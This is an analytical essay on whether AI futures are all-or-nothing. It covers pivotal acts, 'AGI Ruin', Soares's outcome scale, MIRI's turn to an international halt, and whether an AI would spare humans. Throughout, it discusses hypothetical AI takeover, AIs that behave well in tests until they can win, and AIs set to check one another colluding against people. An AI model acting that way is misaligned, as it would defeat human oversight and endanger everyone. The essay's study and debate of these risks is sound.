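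In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. Yudkowsky thought this could by itself make the difference between an AI that achieves "~100% of value" and one that achieves "~0% of value". Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not make that difference.

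A simple calculation shows why he thought one safe AI was not enough. Suppose six teams will each build a superintelligence, and each has a 90% chance of building it safely. If no team stops the others, all six must succeed, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With twenty teams it is about 12%. But if the first team succeeds and then prevents the others from trying, the chance is 90% however many teams there are. This argument requires many attempts and failures that nobody can undo, but it doesn't require human values to be fragile.

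Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a bad one. By Arbital's definition, a card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not. This standard is stricter than Maxipok, under which a single percentage point is an enormous gain.

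The stricter standard was meant to keep researchers from justifying easy work. Yudkowsky's examples of such work were papers on self-driving trucks and unemployment, and on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. His objection was that researchers could connect either subject to the fate of the galaxy through enough intermediate steps. Liability was one of the topics Hanson had wanted studied in 2008, so here the all-or-nothing view ruled out a specific research topic.

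Yudkowsky was right that people stretch concepts to fit the work they already want to do. But his standard would also rule out fifty separate projects that each raised the chance of success by one percentage point, even if together they raised it from 40% to 90%. His standard works best if no such set of small improvements exists.

Few people read the page at first. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, its author began hearing people discuss the term only in 2020, and thought most of them had picked it up from context without reading the definition. The term spread quickly after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021.

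In April 2022, Critch objected to AI teams planning to shut down every other project by force, even without violence. He argued that such a plan gives rivals a reason to distrust the team and race against it, and makes cooperation harder within the team. He also thought the plan's defenders had overlooked that people with a powerful, safe AI could instead demonstrate the danger to others and help governments regulate computing hardware.

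In the example of the six teams, Critch's objection would be decisive if the plan made everyone hurry and cut the first team's chance of success from 90% to 50%. The world would then do slightly worse than if six unhurried teams all went ahead. The objection would be much weaker with twenty teams, because letting them all go ahead is so dangerous. Another critic asked which events of the past three billion years would have counted as pivotal acts, and suspected that looking for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but even harder one.

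### "If there are any survivors"

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that he would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he was not asking for provable safety or for an AI with exactly human values. In the edition on MIRI's website, he summarizes the standard as "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

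He also explained why he had given up on the 2004 plan to make the first powerful AI a Sovereign running coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI would have to learn something too complicated to get right on the first attempt. He thought the alternative, a corrigible AI, was slightly less hopeless. But he compared training a capable machine to accept correction to teaching it arithmetic with the exception that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems and fail on new ones.

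Yudkowsky became more pessimistic even though the standard for success had fallen a long way, because his main worry had never depended on a high standard. He wrote that most of the danger came from having to succeed at the "first critical try". People can learn from weaker systems, but a sufficiently bad mistake with a stronger one would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

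Yudkowsky also still believed, as he had at the 2013 strategy meeting, that hardly any projects would end up with a middling level of assurance. In 2022 he wrote that anyone who got the risk below near-certain death for everybody could probably get it below 5% with "only slightly more effort". He gave no detailed argument for this, and it is an odd expectation for engineering, where the last few percentage points often take the most work.

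"AGI Ruin" also contains Yudkowsky's most careful answer to people who want to learn from weak systems. He considers one problem, an AI that deliberately looks better behaved than it is, and guesses that it is about average in how early it appears. If so, around half of all the problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their makers. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on stronger machines. He thought this sounded "possibly kinda hard". Højmark and colleagues have since made progress by doing something like the reproduction step for one problem, reward-seeking, though nobody knows how many problems there are.

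### Soares's scale

In 2022 Soares, with help from Bensinger, sorted possible futures into seven kinds. He considered all the space that people could reach before meeting natural limits or aliens.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations |
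| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with plenty of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares thought strong utopia was practically certain if people solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If they built one that was not aimed at this, he estimated about a 90% chance of a universe with hardly any conscious experience and about a 10% chance of one that was still better than nothing.

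He also imagined humans who somehow never built superintelligence. He gave them a 50% chance of losing their region to evolved aliens, a 30% chance of losing it to an AI built by aliens, and a 20% chance of keeping it. He thought humans left to themselves would probably do fine, but far less well than with a friendly superintelligence. He warned that all these numbers were rough and unstable.

Forethought's writers describe a common view that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on solving alignment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this view, saying that people also need to prepare for the many other changes that rapid progress in AI would bring. Soares does hold the view about the final value of a future with superintelligence. He names the outcomes in between and considers them possible, but gives them very little probability. Yudkowsky's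 forecast in "AGI Ruin" is similar. If nothing changes, he expects self-copying probes to spread from Earth at nearly the speed of light and turn every galaxy they reach into something of "insignificant value".

MIRI no longer takes an all-or-nothing view of a particular AI's goals. It now draws the line at survival, because survivors can take their time over the harder question of what the future should be like, even if the AI that gave them that time was very incomplete. In 2013, Bostrom similarly argued for reaching a position from which wiser people could work out the rest.

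The argument is weakest in its step from survival to a near-best future. Soares largely assumes this step in his success scenario, where the superintelligence is already aimed at what people would ideally want. None of his four scenarios is specifically about an AI that faithfully obeys a company or a president with ordinary ambitions. Everyone might survive such an AI, but the outcome could fall almost anywhere on his scale. MacAskill and Assadi's objection to Dichotomy applies fully to this case.

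### From research to a halt

After MIRI admitted in 2020 that its newer research had largely failed, its leaders lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In *Time* magazine on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike.

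MIRI followed in January 2024, announcing that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third, because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed before a catastrophe. It now sought an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more intelligent than people. That year it also parted with the small team that had continued its mathematical work. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance researchers published a draft agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4 had taken about twenty times as many, by common estimates.

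The goal of a halt fits awkwardly with what Yudkowsky had written about pivotal acts. He had classed a world government that closely monitored dangerous technology as only a borderline case of one, and he had dismissed one proposed use of AI partly because it would leave the world "neither safe nor destroyed". A halt would leave the world in that condition, perhaps for decades. MIRI's leaders still want a friendly superintelligence eventually, after a halt, but for the first time MIRI was putting most of its effort into bringing about an intermediate world.

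The all-or-nothing view explains part of this change. People who expect almost any superintelligence to be fatal will try to prevent one if they cannot make it safe. But MIRI held much the same view in 2013, when it preferred doing research to trying to stop anyone from building one. Its position changed after it revised its estimates of how much time was left and how well the research was going.

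### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, and "It" refers to a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the AI's output scores well, and the AI acquires whatever drives happen to produce that output, without anyone specifying them. When the AI gets new options, those drives can lead it away from what the developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies none. An alien observing early humans could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual desires to be at least as strange, and think very few strange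 desires would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people.

Next, they argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, though nobody can say exactly how. Finally, they argue that developers can't solve the problem by trial and error, because all the testing happens before an AI is able to kill everyone and the solution has to work after that point. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground and still lose because they can't reach it to make repairs. They conclude that governments should stop the work everywhere.

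MacAskill, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, was disappointed by the book. In a review that month, he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares move too easily from the claim that alignment will be imperfect to the claim that the result will be catastrophic, since an AI's goals can differ from the intended ones without giving it a reason to seize power. He also thought evolution was a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution has no purpose or foresight, while developers can choose their training data, test for particular faults and examine a model's inner workings. He expected developers to learn from a series of increasingly capable systems, some of which would help with the research.

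A misaligned AI might not be dangerous if it is averse to risk. Suppose an AI can have 30% of some resource by agreement, or attack and have a 50% chance of taking all of it. If each unit is worth as much to it as the last, it should attack, because its expected share is 50%. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets, the agreement is worth √0.3, or about 0.55, and the attack only 0.5. The two AIs have equally selfish goals, but only the second will make a deal. Even the second will attack once its chance of success passes about 55%, so risk aversion offers less protection as AIs become more powerful.

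Yudkowsky had rejected one version of MacAskill's complaint in "AGI Ruin", writing that anyone who thought he was demanding perfect alignment had "failed at reading comprehension". Bensinger wrote MIRI's longer answer to the review and objected mainly to MacAskill's conclusion. He argued that MacAskill agreed companies were racing to build something that might kill everyone, but still opposed the measures that would stop them.

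Neither reply fully settles the point about imperfect alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need small errors to be fatal if the errors will be large, as their sucralose example is supposed to show. But the human case is more mixed than they suggest. Contraception looks like a complete failure for a process that selected only for reproduction, yet there are more than eight billion people, so in reproductive terms the error has not yet been a disaster. Birth rates are falling in most countries and the population could still collapse, but at present humans are a fairly good example of partial misalignment.

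Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected instead that the argument still relied on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defended. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can study machines only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Max Harms of MIRI answered that the book needs only the division between before and after, which exists however smooth the progress is, because at some point one system will be the first that could succeed if it tried.

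Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the first dangerous attempt. Collier's point is about how much that attempt will differ from earlier ones. A pilot's first solo flight is also a first attempt that could be fatal, and it usually goes well because it is so similar to the dozens of flights before it. But Yudkowsky's old objection to testing still applies, because an AI that knew it could not yet win might behave well in every earlier test. The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can detect deception in AIs that are still too weak to win.

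### Would an AI spare people?

The title's claim that everyone would die is separate from the claim that an AI would take over. An AI might take control of the universe and let people live, and some people who expect a takeover doubt that it would kill us all.

An AI would give up very little by sparing people. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave Earth that share and use almost all the rest. In September 2024 Yudkowsky replied that the small size of the sacrifice would not give an AI a reason to make it. He noted that the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, was about $77, and that Arnault would not send someone that amount just because he would never miss it.

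This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare us just because doing so would take few resources. But Christiano had argued in a 2023 reply to Soares that an AI might also have a very slight motive to spare us. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and an AI that learned from human writing might do the same, perhaps devoting a millionth or a trillionth of its resources to it. Suppose an AI values its own projects in proportion to the resources they get, and also puts some value on people staying alive. It will leave us our sunlight if that value is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of what it could make with the Sun's whole output. As a share of the output of 10²² reachable star systems, that sunlight is less than one part in 10³¹.

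Yudkowsky and Soares have two main answers. The first is that sparing people would require a larger sacrifice than it seems, because early on Earth is all the AI has and the people on it might build a rival. The second is that an AI that cared slightly about people would be unlikely to care about them as they are. Someone who enjoys the company of wolves may end up with a pug. An AI with a faint liking for something human might likewise find that a creature it had designed itself satisfied that liking better.

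In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, so he thought most people would survive in about half of takeovers. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That is more than twice his figure for takeover, so he thought much could go wrong without one.

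More recently, a participant in an online discussion about alignment defended the dichotomy, suggesting that the future might reliably end in either extinction or utopia. The participant called a future in which superintelligent AIs preserve the human status quo a "knife's edge", because the AIs would have to care enough not to kill people, but not enough to give them long lives or a share of the stars. Since human welfare would take so few of the AIs' resources, the participant thought utopia was more likely than a middling outcome, though not necessarily more likely than extinction. Someone replied that AIs might turn out like strange, somewhat smarter humans, as weakly aligned with us as people are with one another. These AIs would take over, solve alignment for their own successors, and not give humanity even 1% of the future merely because it was here first.

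The difference in scale between keeping people alive and giving them a large share of the universe counts against the all-or-nothing view. An AI would need to give up less than one part in 10³¹ of the reachable universe to keep people alive on Earth. Giving them a tenth of it would take more than 10³⁰ times as much, so an AI could easily be willing to do the first but not the second.

The outcome depends, though, on how much the AI values giving people more once they already have some. Let *w* be the weight it gives to people and *s* the share of resources they receive. If it maximises (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) + *ws*, it gives people nothing when *w* is below one half and everything when *w* is above. If it maximises (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln *s*, it gives them a share equal to *w*. The first AI produces an all-or-nothing future, while the second can produce any future in between. Nobody knows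 which is the better model of a real AI, and the answer may depend on how developers train it.

Whether such a world counts as survival depends on the definition. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as not surviving if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. Losing political control to AIs does not count if people still run their own lives, so people living freely on an Earth surrounded by machines would have survived. By Bostrom's definition, the same world would probably be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly all its potential. The participant who defended the dichotomy was less demanding than Bostrom, and would not have considered it a tragedy if AIs kept 90% of the galaxy and people flourished in the rest.

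### Research under a halt

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy us, people may ban it, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to try. Each calls for different work. MIRI has in effect bet on the ban. It favours research on how to track AI chips, verify that countries keep an agreement and decide which experiments are too dangerous to allow. Yudkowsky and Soares also support efforts to make people more intelligent, hoping they could then solve alignment. Yudkowsky had listed a strong version of this among his possible pivotal acts.

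MIRI expects little from most of the technical work at AI companies. In "AGI Ruin," Yudkowsky gave reasons for each kind. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the mistakes too. AIs assigned to check one another may cooperate against us instead. Research on what happens inside a model might reveal that it is planning to kill us, but this would not tell anyone how to build a powerful model that has no such plan. If one company then refused to run the model, another would destroy the world with its own AI two years later.

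The last of these reasons assumes that the race continues. If governments could be persuaded to stop it, proof that a model was plotting would be among the most useful things a researcher could give them. Cappelen and colleagues likewise suggest that people who are relying on a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to bring one about. Unlike its old strategy, MIRI's new one therefore gives it a reason to want careful studies of flawed, half-aligned systems.

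A halt also raises questions about gradual change that MIRI has seldom studied. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that could last for thousands of years, and they point out that every country and company would have an interest in breaking it. MIRI needs a halt to last only until superintelligence can be made safe, but nobody knows how long that would take. The governments enforcing the agreement would change many times, and so would their citizens' expectations of it.
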